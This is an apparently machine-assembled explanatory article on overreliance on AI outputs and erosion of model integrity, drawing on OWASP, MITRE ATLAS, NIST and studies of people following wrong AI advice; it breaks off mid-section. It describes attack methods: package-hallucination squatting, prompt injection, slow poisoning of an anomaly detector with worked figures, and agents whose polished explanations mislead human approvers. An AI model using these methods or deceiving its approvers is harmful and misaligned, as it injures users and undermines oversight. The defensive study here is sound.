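# Overreliance on AI outputs as a security risk, and the erosion of model integrity

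## What overreliance and erosion of model integrity mean

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on a model's wrong output when a feasible check would have revealed the error. It becomes a security risk when an attacker can influence the output or predict its errors. A model has integrity when it behaves as its owners tested and intended, with no unauthorised change to its behaviour, data or stored memory. Erosion of model integrity means a gradual decline in a model's performance caused by hostile inputs, and the loss of confidence that follows. Security organisations list both problems in their catalogues of threats to AI systems, but the names have changed over the years and do not always match.

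In one example of overreliance, a developer asks a coding assistant how to read an unusual file format, and the assistant replies with plausible code whose first line loads a made-up package. An attacker has already asked the assistant similar questions, noticed that this name keeps coming up, and uploaded a malicious package under that name to the public repository from which developers download packages. When the developer runs the install command, it succeeds and puts the attacker's code on the developer's machine. A short version of this example appears among the attack scenarios in *LLM09*, an entry in the first list of language-model risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation.

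The package name is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as confidently as a true one. Here the attacker only exploited an error the model was already making, but attackers can also cause the error. An adversarial input is data that an attacker makes or chooses to get the output they want. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction though neither its operator nor its user intended it as one, such as a comment in a downloaded file telling the assistant to recommend a particular package. Data poisoning is planting or altering data that a model will learn from or retrieve, such as a batch of fake tutorials that all load the same package. Retrieval means fetching documents for a model to read before it answers, so a planted page can take effect without any new training. If the assistant is an agent, a model that takes actions through software tools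 as well as writing text, it may run the install command itself, in which case no developer sees the package name before the code runs.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), an American research non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats the package trick as two techniques. The attacker first prompts models to find out which names they invent, then publishes something real under one of those names. This works with packages, web addresses, commands, company names and email addresses. Different models have invented the same names, so an attack aimed at users of one assistant may also affect users of another.

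The word "feasible" matters in the definition of overreliance because without it, every accepted error would count, including errors that nobody could have caught in the time available. The check also has to be one that can reveal the problem. Once the attacker has registered the name, the package exists, so a developer who looks it up in the repository will find it and feel reassured. Checking when the package first appeared, who maintains it and whether any known project uses it takes a few minutes and would often expose the attack. A developer who skips these checks is overrelying, but one who accepts a well-disguised package with years of plausible history probably is not.

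### From the user's mistake to the system's

Overreliance had its own entry, number nine, in OWASP's first list. OWASP described a model that gives erroneous information "in an authoritative manner" and warned of security breaches, legal trouble and reputational damage when "people or systems" trust that information without confirmation. The warning covers systems as well as people, which matters for what came later.

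The next edition changed the heading to *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. OWASP's new entry is mainly about false or misleading output that appears credible, and it treats overreliance as "a related issue" that arises when users trust the text too much and fail to verify it. That wording makes users responsible for failing to catch the model's errors, which does not fit OWASP's own examples very well. In one, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers, and the airline lost the lawsuit that followed. It is reasonable for travellers to believe an airline's own website. In another, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough, and patients are harmed. OWASP attributed that failure to poor oversight and an unreliable system, and noted that it needed no attacker.

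OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list in August 2026, and Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. The new definition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports it, covers wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's next action. The rise proves little by itself because OWASP also changed its method, giving recorded incidents a quarter of the weight and practitioners' votes the rest. The new wording is more interesting because it also covers automated processes and agents, which cannot be careless in any ordinary sense.

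*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security vendor Mend.io, points out that programs now use model output to call tools, write production code, work out a system's state and approve actions. In such a chain, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", according to the OWASP document as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, another vendor, gives the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw in a codebase, which an on-call engineer then spends three hours looking for.

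Overreliance can be a fault in a system's design. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, an account of the same risk by the training company SecureFlag, lists an unauthorised refund among the possible harms. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that they returned a parcel last week. The model repeats this as fact, and the refund tool acts on the model's statement and sends the money. No employee trusted the model's output too much, because none read it. The overreliance lies in the decision, made when the system was built, to let the tool act on that statement without consulting the warehouse record. A check was feasible, and SecureFlag advises confirming the order's actual state from an authoritative source before the tool runs.

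The remedy depends on whether the user or the system is at fault. If the user is at fault, the system's owner can train users, print a disclaimer and do nothing more. If the system is at fault, the owner has to put a check between the output and the action, or limit what the action can reach. OWASP never recommended only one of these approaches, and its first list called for both automatic validation and warnings to users. The first entry on overreliance covered systems as well as users, the second narrowed the risk to users, and the third widened it again. In 2026 the emphasis is clearly on controlling the system. In a release that September, OWASP (2026) quoted Steve Wilson, who founded the list, as saying that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and should put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

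Under the new definition, overreliance does not depend on why the output is wrong. SecureFlag treats prompt injection and data poisoning as separate risks that may cause a false output, and uses "misinformation" only for the resulting failure, when a false statement leads to a harmful decision. The developer who installs the fake package makes the same mistake whether the assistant invented the name or an attacker planted it. An attacker's involvement affects how often the wrong output appears and how much damage it does.

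OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents. According to Invicti, the main list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agents' list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. The human is again the target in its ninth entry, ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, summarises the entry: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* adds that agents can sound helpful and emotionally aware, so people come to trust them as they would a human expert. An attacker or a badly designed product can exploit that trust to extract sensitive information or win approval for something risky.

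In the package case, which is an example of Misinformation, the attacker needs only a false statement that somebody fails to check. Under ASI09, the attacker also gives the person who must approve an action a convincing reason to say yes. MITRE lists similar techniques, in which an attacker's prompt makes a response look more trustworthy through its tone, links or citations. A citation can be invented, or it can be accurate but lead to a document the attacker wrote. Adding a human approval step is therefore not a reliable cure for overreliance, because the attacker can target that step.

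### Erosion in MITRE's terms and in NIST's

The standard definition of erosion of model integrity comes from ATLAS, where it is numbered AML.T0031. According to MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, attackers "degrade the target model's performance with adversarial data inputs" in order "to erode confidence in the system over time". The victim then has to both try to fix the system and do by hand the work it was meant to automate.

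Suppose an attacker controls a few hundred accounts on a mail service whose spam filter learns from its users. Week after week, the attacker marks ordinary business emails as spam, and the filter gradually learns to hide invoices. Staff complain, then start checking the junk folder every morning, and eventually somebody switches the filter off. The company has lost the use of its filter and many working hours, although nobody broke into the mail server or stole anything. Attacks of this kind are older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers.

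MITRE lists the technique under "Impact", the group of attacks that do the final damage. It includes eroding confidence in AI systems there alongside manipulating, interrupting and destroying them, so loss of confidence can itself be an attacker's goal. MITRE added the entry in 2021 and grades it "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

MITRE added a related technique, *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059), in 2025 and gives it the lower grade "Demonstrated". The attacker poisons or manipulates parts of a dataset so that it becomes less useful, people trust it less, and they spend effort on correcting errors. The two techniques can form a single attack, because a model that learns from a spoiled dataset may well perform worse. An attack can also damage a dataset without damaging any model. For example, a research group may find forged records in a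 shared medical dataset and spend months cleaning it before any model has learned from it.

The word "integrity" is confusing for anyone who moves between MITRE's catalogue and the terminology of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's reference report on attacks against machine learning (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks on predictive models by the property that the attacker violates. An integrity violation forces a model to "misperform against its intended objectives" and give the predictions the attacker wants, for instance by classing a piece of malware as clean. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. This category includes attacks such as floods of requests, but also data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with the model's parameters) when they serve that end. This is reasonable enough, since people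 whose spam filter is wrong half the time no longer have reliable access to spam filtering.

MITRE therefore classifies an attack that makes a model generally worse as erosion of integrity, while NIST classifies it as an availability breakdown. NIST's "integrity" heading covers evasion, backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off) and other attacks meant to produce a chosen outcome. A reader who searches only that heading will miss much of the research on general degradation, which is listed under "availability".

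### What counts as erosion

Erosion of model integrity is a lasting loss of performance caused by an attacker. The definition excludes temporary losses and losses with other causes, even though they can look similar.

A single fooled prediction does not count as erosion of model integrity. MITRE lists it as a separate technique, "Evade AI Model", in which an attacker alters one piece of data so that the model misclassifies it. If a disguised virus gets past a scanner, the owner has to deal with the virus, but the scanner checks later files as well as it did before.

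A long run of such inputs is harder to classify. If hundreds of disguised files arrive every day, the scanner's performance in service falls and stays low, although the model itself has not changed. If the scanner also learns from the files it sees, or stores notes about them in memory, each hostile file can have a lasting effect, and the scanner gets worse on everybody else's files too. MITRE's phrase "adversarial data inputs" could cover both situations, and the owner sees a sustained decline in both. Blocking the hostile files restores a scanner that has not learned from them, but one that has learned from them must be retrained on clean data or replaced with an older copy.

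Denial of service differs from erosion in that the answers users do receive are as good as before. In MITRE's "Denial of AI Service", the attacker floods a system with requests or sends inputs that demand a great deal of useless computation, so answers arrive late or not at all. A related technique, "Cost Harvesting", drives up the victim's bill. Both share with erosion the aim of making the system a burden to its owner, but security teams have to distinguish them from erosion because limiting the number of requests does nothing against a trickle of poisoned feedback.

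Drift is any change in a model's performance over time, and erosion is the part caused by an attacker. A model that detects card fraud gets worse without any attack when shoppers change their habits. Decline with and without an attacker can look identical on the owner's chart of monthly accuracy. To tell them apart, the owner needs evidence about where the inputs came from, whether they cluster around a few accounts, and whether the errors benefit someone. Without that evidence, the owner may retrain the model on data that an attacker has corrupted. NIST's taxonomy leaves failures without an adversary out of its scope, but the owner has to consider both.

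MITRE's definition also combines a loss of performance, which an owner can measure by testing the model, with a loss of confidence among its users. Either can occur without the other. Performance can fall for months before users notice and lose confidence. Confidence can also collapse after two or three embarrassing errors, even if the model is as accurate as ever, and it can stay low long after engineers have repaired a real fault. A sustained loss of performance is the better test of whether erosion has happened, because counting lost confidence alone would turn any successful smear campaign against a product into an attack on its integrity. But confidence has to be measured separately too, since much of the harm MITRE describes, the work redone by hand, depends on what people believe about the model.

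### Four cases

Each model output is right or wrong, and the person or program that receives it accepts or rejects it.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output right** | The model does its job | Under-reliance: someone redoes or discards good work |
| **Output wrong** | Overreliance, if a feasible check would have shown the error | The check does its job |

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing the output when it is right. A common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over other evidence. More generally, overreliance comes from trusting a model more than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance comes from trusting it less.

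A reviewer's trust in a model can match its reliability on average and still be misplaced on individual outputs. Suppose a model is right 90 times in 100, and a reviewer accepts 90 outputs in 100 but picks them at random. On average, the reviewer accepts 81 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, and rejects 9 right ones and 1 wrong one. That is 18 errors, even though the acceptance rate equals the model's accuracy. Good reliance requires telling which outputs are wrong, and knowing the model's overall accuracy does not let the reviewer do that.

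An eroding attack changes how many outputs fall in each cell of the table, and the result depends on how quickly the reviewer's trust adjusts to the model's performance. Suppose an attacker lowers the same model from 90 right answers in 100 to 70, and the reviewer, unaware of the change, accepts everything. Wrong outputs accepted rise from 10 to 30, so the first effect of erosion is more overreliance. If the reviewer then finds out and redoes every task by hand, no wrong output gets through, but 70 right ones are wasted. If engineers later restore the model to 90 and the reviewer still redoes everything, the waste grows to 90 in 100. An attacker who wanted the company to stop using the model has then succeeded and does not need to keep attacking.

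Reviewers cannot see most of this. They always know whether an output was accepted or rejected, but they learn whether it was right only through ground-truth feedback, which means being told the right answer after the decision. In many jobs that feedback comes late or never. An owner can get some of the same information from a seeded-error test, which mixes known wrong outputs with real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch.

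Correcting one of these errors can also make the other worse. If reviewers heed a general warning that the model makes mistakes, they reject more of its outputs, including good ones. Overreliance falls, but the organisation loses some of the model's benefit, which is also what an attacker who erodes confidence in the model hopes to achieve. A check that identifies the incorrect outputs avoids this trade-off, but it usually takes more work than a warning.

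## Calculating the cost of misplaced trust and of slow attacks

### When a check pays

A check is worth doing when, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that the check catches a wrong output, L the loss from acting on one, and c the cost of the check. Without any checking, the average loss per output is p × L. The check removes a share d of that loss, so it pays when

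p × d × L > c

Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, each error loses $500, and a $10 check catches 80% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per output, which is $2 less than it costs, so skipping it is rational. Accepting a wrong output still counts as overreliance whenever the check would have revealed the error, so a sensible policy can produce a small but steady amount of overreliance.

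An attacker changes the result. Suppose one output in 1,000 is hostile and acting on it costs $50,000, as it might if a developer installed a package that stole the company's passwords. The check now prevents a further 0.001 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $40 of loss per output, which raises its total benefit to $48, almost five times its cost. Reviewers can easily miss this in ordinary work, because a reviewer who handles 100 outputs has a 90% chance of meeting no hostile ones, and after 1,000 outputs the chance is still 37%. In those 1,000 outputs the reviewer also meets about 20 ordinary errors, and learns from them that errors cost little.

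A long clean record is weak evidence that hostile outputs are rare enough to ignore. The ordinary benefit in this example falls $2 short of the cost, and one hostile output in every 20,000 would make up the difference. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of the time that AI saves, applies the standard statistical rule that a reviewer must check about 3/q outputs and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. Ruling out a rate of one in 20,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 60,000 clean checks. The result holds only while the rate stays the same, and an attacker can begin after the audit ends.

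People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds, and half sampled outcomes until they felt ready to choose. In one problem, a 2.5% chance of 32 points was worth slightly more on average than a 25% chance of 3 points. The rare prize was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds and 12% of those who sampled. Small samples were one cause. In another problem, 18 of 25 participants never saw a prize that had a 10% chance of appearing. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a later review, puts the average gap between the two ways of learning at 13.3 percentage points for probabilities of 5% and lower. These were gambles for small sums, but the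 results suggest that an owner should tell reviewers the estimated rate of hostile outputs instead of leaving them to discover it.

The extra $40 also depends on the check catching hostile outputs as often as ordinary ones. A repository lookup, for instance, no longer helps once an attacker has registered the made-up package name, so d is zero for the hostile output and the benefit stays at $8. In this example, catching just over 4% of hostile outputs would make checking worth its cost, so a small improvement against attacks can be worth more than a large one against ordinary errors.

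### Who bears the loss

Catching an error recovers less than all of L, because somebody must redo the work and may get it wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this with the "verification surplus", which is the stake multiplied by the chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds, minus the cost of that attempt. If redoing the task costs $50 and succeeds 90% of the time, catching a $500 error is worth $400, and the ordinary benefit of the check falls from $8 to $6.40.

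The larger difficulty is that the person who checks rarely bears the full loss. An employee who feels a tenth of the company's losses gains $4.80 from a check that takes $10 worth of effort, so the employee skips it, even though the company would gain $48. Huang and colleagues show that AI can make a worker less valuable to an institution in this way even if the worker has no bias and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. The change can also be abrupt, because a slight difference in someone's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from checking carefully to not checking at all.

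*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes a similar argument about security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, advice that prevented every attack would waste more time than it saved if it took each user more than 0.98 seconds a day. Banks also refunded most fraud losses, which left users with even less to gain from following the advice. The argument is sound for harms of that size, but a compromise that spreads from one employee's machine to thousands of customers would justify far more effort.

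People can also defer to a model that is less accurate than they are because solving the problem themselves takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a rational person who accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of effort divided by the stakes. If solving the problem costs $10 of effort and the difference between a right and a wrong answer is $100, someone who is right 89% of the time should still accept the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time. The accuracy advantage needed to justify the effort shrinks as the stakes rise, which is another reason to tell people about rare, expensive attacks.

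Underestimating a model's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. Lijo treats checking as a search in which a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one that escapes. Checking then saves time overall whenever the error rate is above about 0.85%. When the true rate is well above that, a reviewer who believes it to be ten times lower spends about 12 fewer minutes reviewing but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once escaped errors are counted. A reviewer who believes it to be ten times higher loses only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the rate should therefore err on the side of checking too much.

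Giving the decision to another model does not remove the problem. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When Lijo understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether models pay for a check on an imperfect partner only when it is worthwhile. Skipping the check was best in 32 scenarios and buying it was best in 42, and the models' first decision was wrong 28.2% of the time. In one scenario, six of seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

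The cost of checking may matter more as models take on longer tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of having experts verify it, which gives firms a growing incentive to use unchecked output.

### How errors change trust

Reviewers rarely know p, so they have to estimate it. In the simplest model, a user's trust is the share of remembered answers that were right. A user who remembers 9 right answers out of 10 starts at 90%. One more error lowers that to 9 of 11, or 82%, and another lowers it to 9 of 12, or 75%. If the user stops relying on the AI when trust falls below 80%, two errors are enough. A user who remembers 90 right answers out of 100 also starts at 90%, but would stop only after 13 errors in a row.

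Early errors damage confidence most in this model because each one makes up a larger share of a short record. Recovery is also slow, since after those two errors the user with the short record needs 18 right answers in a row to return to 90%. An attack meant to make people abandon a system therefore works best in the system's first weeks, while one meant to get them to accept a single damaging output works best once the record is long.

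The result changes if old answers fade from memory. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated users whose trust is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on previous trust and 20% on the latest experience. Under this rule, an error does the same damage to a given level of trust whether the user has seen ten answers or ten thousand, and later successes gradually repair the damage. Over ten tasks, the most harmful plan used only two attacks. Further attacks added nothing or backfired, because users stopped relying on the model and made their own decisions. These users were more accurate than the model, at 90% against 80%, so losing trust in it protected them. When the attacker had two attempts, spreading them between the first and last tasks worked better than making them consecutively, because trust could recover in between. Only experiments that vary the timing of errors can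 show which rule better describes real users.

Both rules assume that users notice errors, but experiments show that people often do not. If users notice one error in three, a model that is right 70 times in 100 appears to be right 90 times in 100. Unnoticed errors count as right answers, so bringing the long record below 80% would then take more than 75 errors in a row instead of 13. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), simulated users learn the truth about an answer only when they verify it, and otherwise get a weaker and overly favourable impression. High trust therefore reduces checking, which keeps trust high. Colleagues can strengthen this effect. When Biswas let users see others accepting answers unchecked, and made this behaviour more attractive to copy, a severity-weighted measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51.

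### How slow poisoning moves a detector

An attacker can also gradually mislead software that learns what is normal from recent data. A detector might describe each web request as a point in space, average the points it has accepted, and accept a new point if it lies within a distance R of that average. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request outside this boundary. The attacker does best by sending a harmless-looking point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts the point and includes it in the average.

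With n points in the average, a new point at distance R moves it by about R/n. The boundary moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out. The total movement after k hostile points depends on whether the detector keeps old data. If it keeps everything, the pool grows and each new point has less influence. The movements are R/(n+1), R/(n+2) and so on, which add up to about R × ln(1 + k/n), where ln is the natural logarithm. If each new point replaces an old one, the pool stays at n and every hostile point moves the average by the same amount, for a total of kR/n.

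With 1,000 points at the start, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of hostile points:

| Distance to move the average | Detector keeps all data | Detector replaces old data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2R | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3R | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove both results for an attacker who knows the detector and its data and controls all the new traffic. A detector that replaces a random old point allows the attacker the same average progress as one that replaces part of the old average. They also simulated a detector that discards the old point most similar to the new one, and found that the attacker still advanced at a steady rate. A detector that keeps every point is safer, but it adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

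Keeping all data also helps little over the distances that mattered in their tests. The 20 kinds of web attack they examined lay only 0.06R to 0.18R beyond the boundary. With 1,000 starting points, moving the average by 0.18R takes about 197 hostile points if the detector keeps everything and 180 if it replaces old data. On real web traffic, with 250 starting points and a detector that replaced old ones, the attacks succeeded after the attacker had supplied at most 35% of the starting number.

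Limiting the attacker's share of the data helps much more. Suppose a fraction ν of new points is hostile and the rest are honest, centred on the original average. Each hostile point pushes the average outwards by R/n, while honest points pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. The two effects balance at a distance of R × ν/(1 − ν), and on average the attacker gets no further, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic, this distance is about 0.05R. Moving the average by 5R would take 83% of the traffic.

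For the 20 web attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they tested an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points. If the boundary moves far enough to exclude them, they no longer pull the average back, so Kloft and Laskov add a second safeguard. When false alarms exceed a set rate, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. These figures apply to detectors that average their data. Large neural networks learn differently, and the amount of hostile data needed to degrade one can only be found through poisoning experiments.

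### Adaptive attackers, correlated errors and tired reviewers

The checking inequality assumes a fixed rate of hostile outputs, but attackers can respond to the checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses this as an inspection game, in which the inspected party knows how much checking to expect. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and detects 80% of the faults in them, has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. These odds hold only if the attacker doesn't know which controls the auditor will choose. If reviewers check only payments above $1,000, an attacker can ask for $999. Even checking everything may not deter an attacker. If 20% of hostile outputs still get through and each is worth $50,000, an attempt brings in $10,000 on average, which is attractive if attempts cost little and failure carries no penalty.

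Correlated errors make extra checks less valuable. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors together miss 4%, but if both rely on the same poisoned document, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Errors also pass from one step of an automated process to the next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for a long chain of agents in which each step can inherit an error or introduce a new one. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error and a check catches 80% of inherited ones, about 2.5% of outputs are wrong in the long run. If the check catches only 20%, 9.3% are wrong, and with no check at all nearly every output eventually becomes wrong. A value of p measured on single steps would badly understate the value of checking such a chain.

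Reviewers also tire, so d falls as they check more. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that checking weakens under mental load and time pressure. In the $10 example with hostile outputs, the check costs more than it saves once the reviewer catches fewer than one error in six. A reviewer who examines 20 outputs a day and catches 80% of their errors will find more errors than a reviewer who rushes through 100 and catches 15%. Applying the inequality can therefore lead to checking every output when a single reviewer would catch more errors by carefully checking a fifth of them.

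## Experiments with people who receive wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by deciding in advance which advice will be right or wrong, then counting how many people follow it. Participants answer questions with help from an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and they are usually not told about any attacker. The results show how often people notice errors and how much less they trust the assistant afterwards. Any estimate of the harm from misplaced trust has to assume values for both.

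### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants talk to an adviser whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and participants got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, in separate conversations of up to five minutes, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with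 the participant.

Some participants received feedback after every conversation on which answer was right, and others never did. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random. In the last conversation, the adviser argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in, 95% on average. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their right answer if the adviser had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

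The first two experiments ended instead with a question on which participants were unsure, and there the adviser's final answer was right about half the time. People gave in far more often:

| Participant's view of the last question | Feedback | Followed an adviser that had been right four times | Followed an adviser that had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
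| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that was always wrong influenced participants about as much as one that was always right. Feedback helped, but 61% of unsure participants still followed an adviser they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong. Each question had only two options, so anyone who relied on that record would have chosen the option the adviser argued against.

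An adviser that is right four times and then argues for a falsehood behaves like a reliable assistant with one corrupted output. Among students who had seen proof of the adviser's good record, 67% accepted the falsehood, compared with 38% of those who had seen no proof. This result matters as much for security as the 21%. The groups had only about 50 people each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But people can learn only an adviser's average reliability from feedback on its past answers, and they can't use that feedback to tell whether the next answer is wrong.

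Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record. After a run of right answers, that figure was 90%, which was not a significant change. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, the share persuaded by the always-wrong adviser fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations. Users seem to trust an assistant at first and stop when they are shown its errors, although five conversations are too few to reveal whether users forget old errors.

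### Noticing an error without distrusting its source

Participants who received no feedback could somewhat distinguish right advice from wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them in 81% of the cases where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. Yet participants who had resisted several false answers trusted the adviser no less in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them followed it.

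They also could not tell mistakes from deception, rating it almost equally likely that the adviser had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that the adviser had instructions to mislead them (5.9). If an employee reports a planted answer as an ordinary error, the security team has no reason to look for an attacker.

The AI was more persuasive when it argued for true answers than for false ones, but only among people who were already confident. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 17 percentage points when a participant was 90% confident and about one point at 50%. People mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where this advantage is smallest. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability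 did not help people resist, but a liking for effortful thinking helped slightly.

Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare recommendation. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message stating "the correct answer", with no reasons and no chance to reply. In the last trial, 17% of them switched to the false answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The adviser's record affected both groups similarly. Among students who saw only the message and received feedback, 25% followed the message if the source had been right before, and 6% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. An attacker who can shape the explanation might make conversation even more persuasive, and conversation did not clearly help students judge the source.

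For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and compared AI advisers with human ones. Some participants talked to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and others to a fellow participant, with both kinds of adviser instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the last conversation, they accepted 63% of the AI's false answers and 33% of the humans'. A good record made the AI more persuasive but had almost no effect on how persuasive the human advisers were.

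The human advisers in this comparison were amateurs, though. They often knew no more than the people they were advising, and 48% of the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. A physicist defending a view about physics would presumably have done better, so the result provides little evidence about whether people trust AI more than they trust experts.

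### When people choose whether to consult the AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) let participants choose whether to open a chat window with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, whereas Jones and colleagues made everyone listen to the adviser. Participants were given seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

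In the first study, with 359 people, participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People with no assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with an assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

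Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The 79.8% figure overstates how much of this the assistant caused. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who gave the same answer as the AI would have made that mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm because it compares people with and without the assistant on the same puzzles.

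The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people did not follow wrong advice more often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it). They were, however, less able to correct it. In an analysis that pooled the three studies, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer they had consulted and replaced it with the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure. Hurried reviewers may therefore be as willing as others to reject a bad output but less able to correct it.

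In the third study, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a $20 lottery ticket entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious.

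The improvement was partial. With money and feedback, people solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, but they solved a puzzle without the assistant 64.2% of the time. Everyone in the treated group received both money and feedback, so the study cannot separate their effects.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In many jobs, the right response to a hard question is to decline to answer and ask somebody else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used,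 answered wrongly almost every time.

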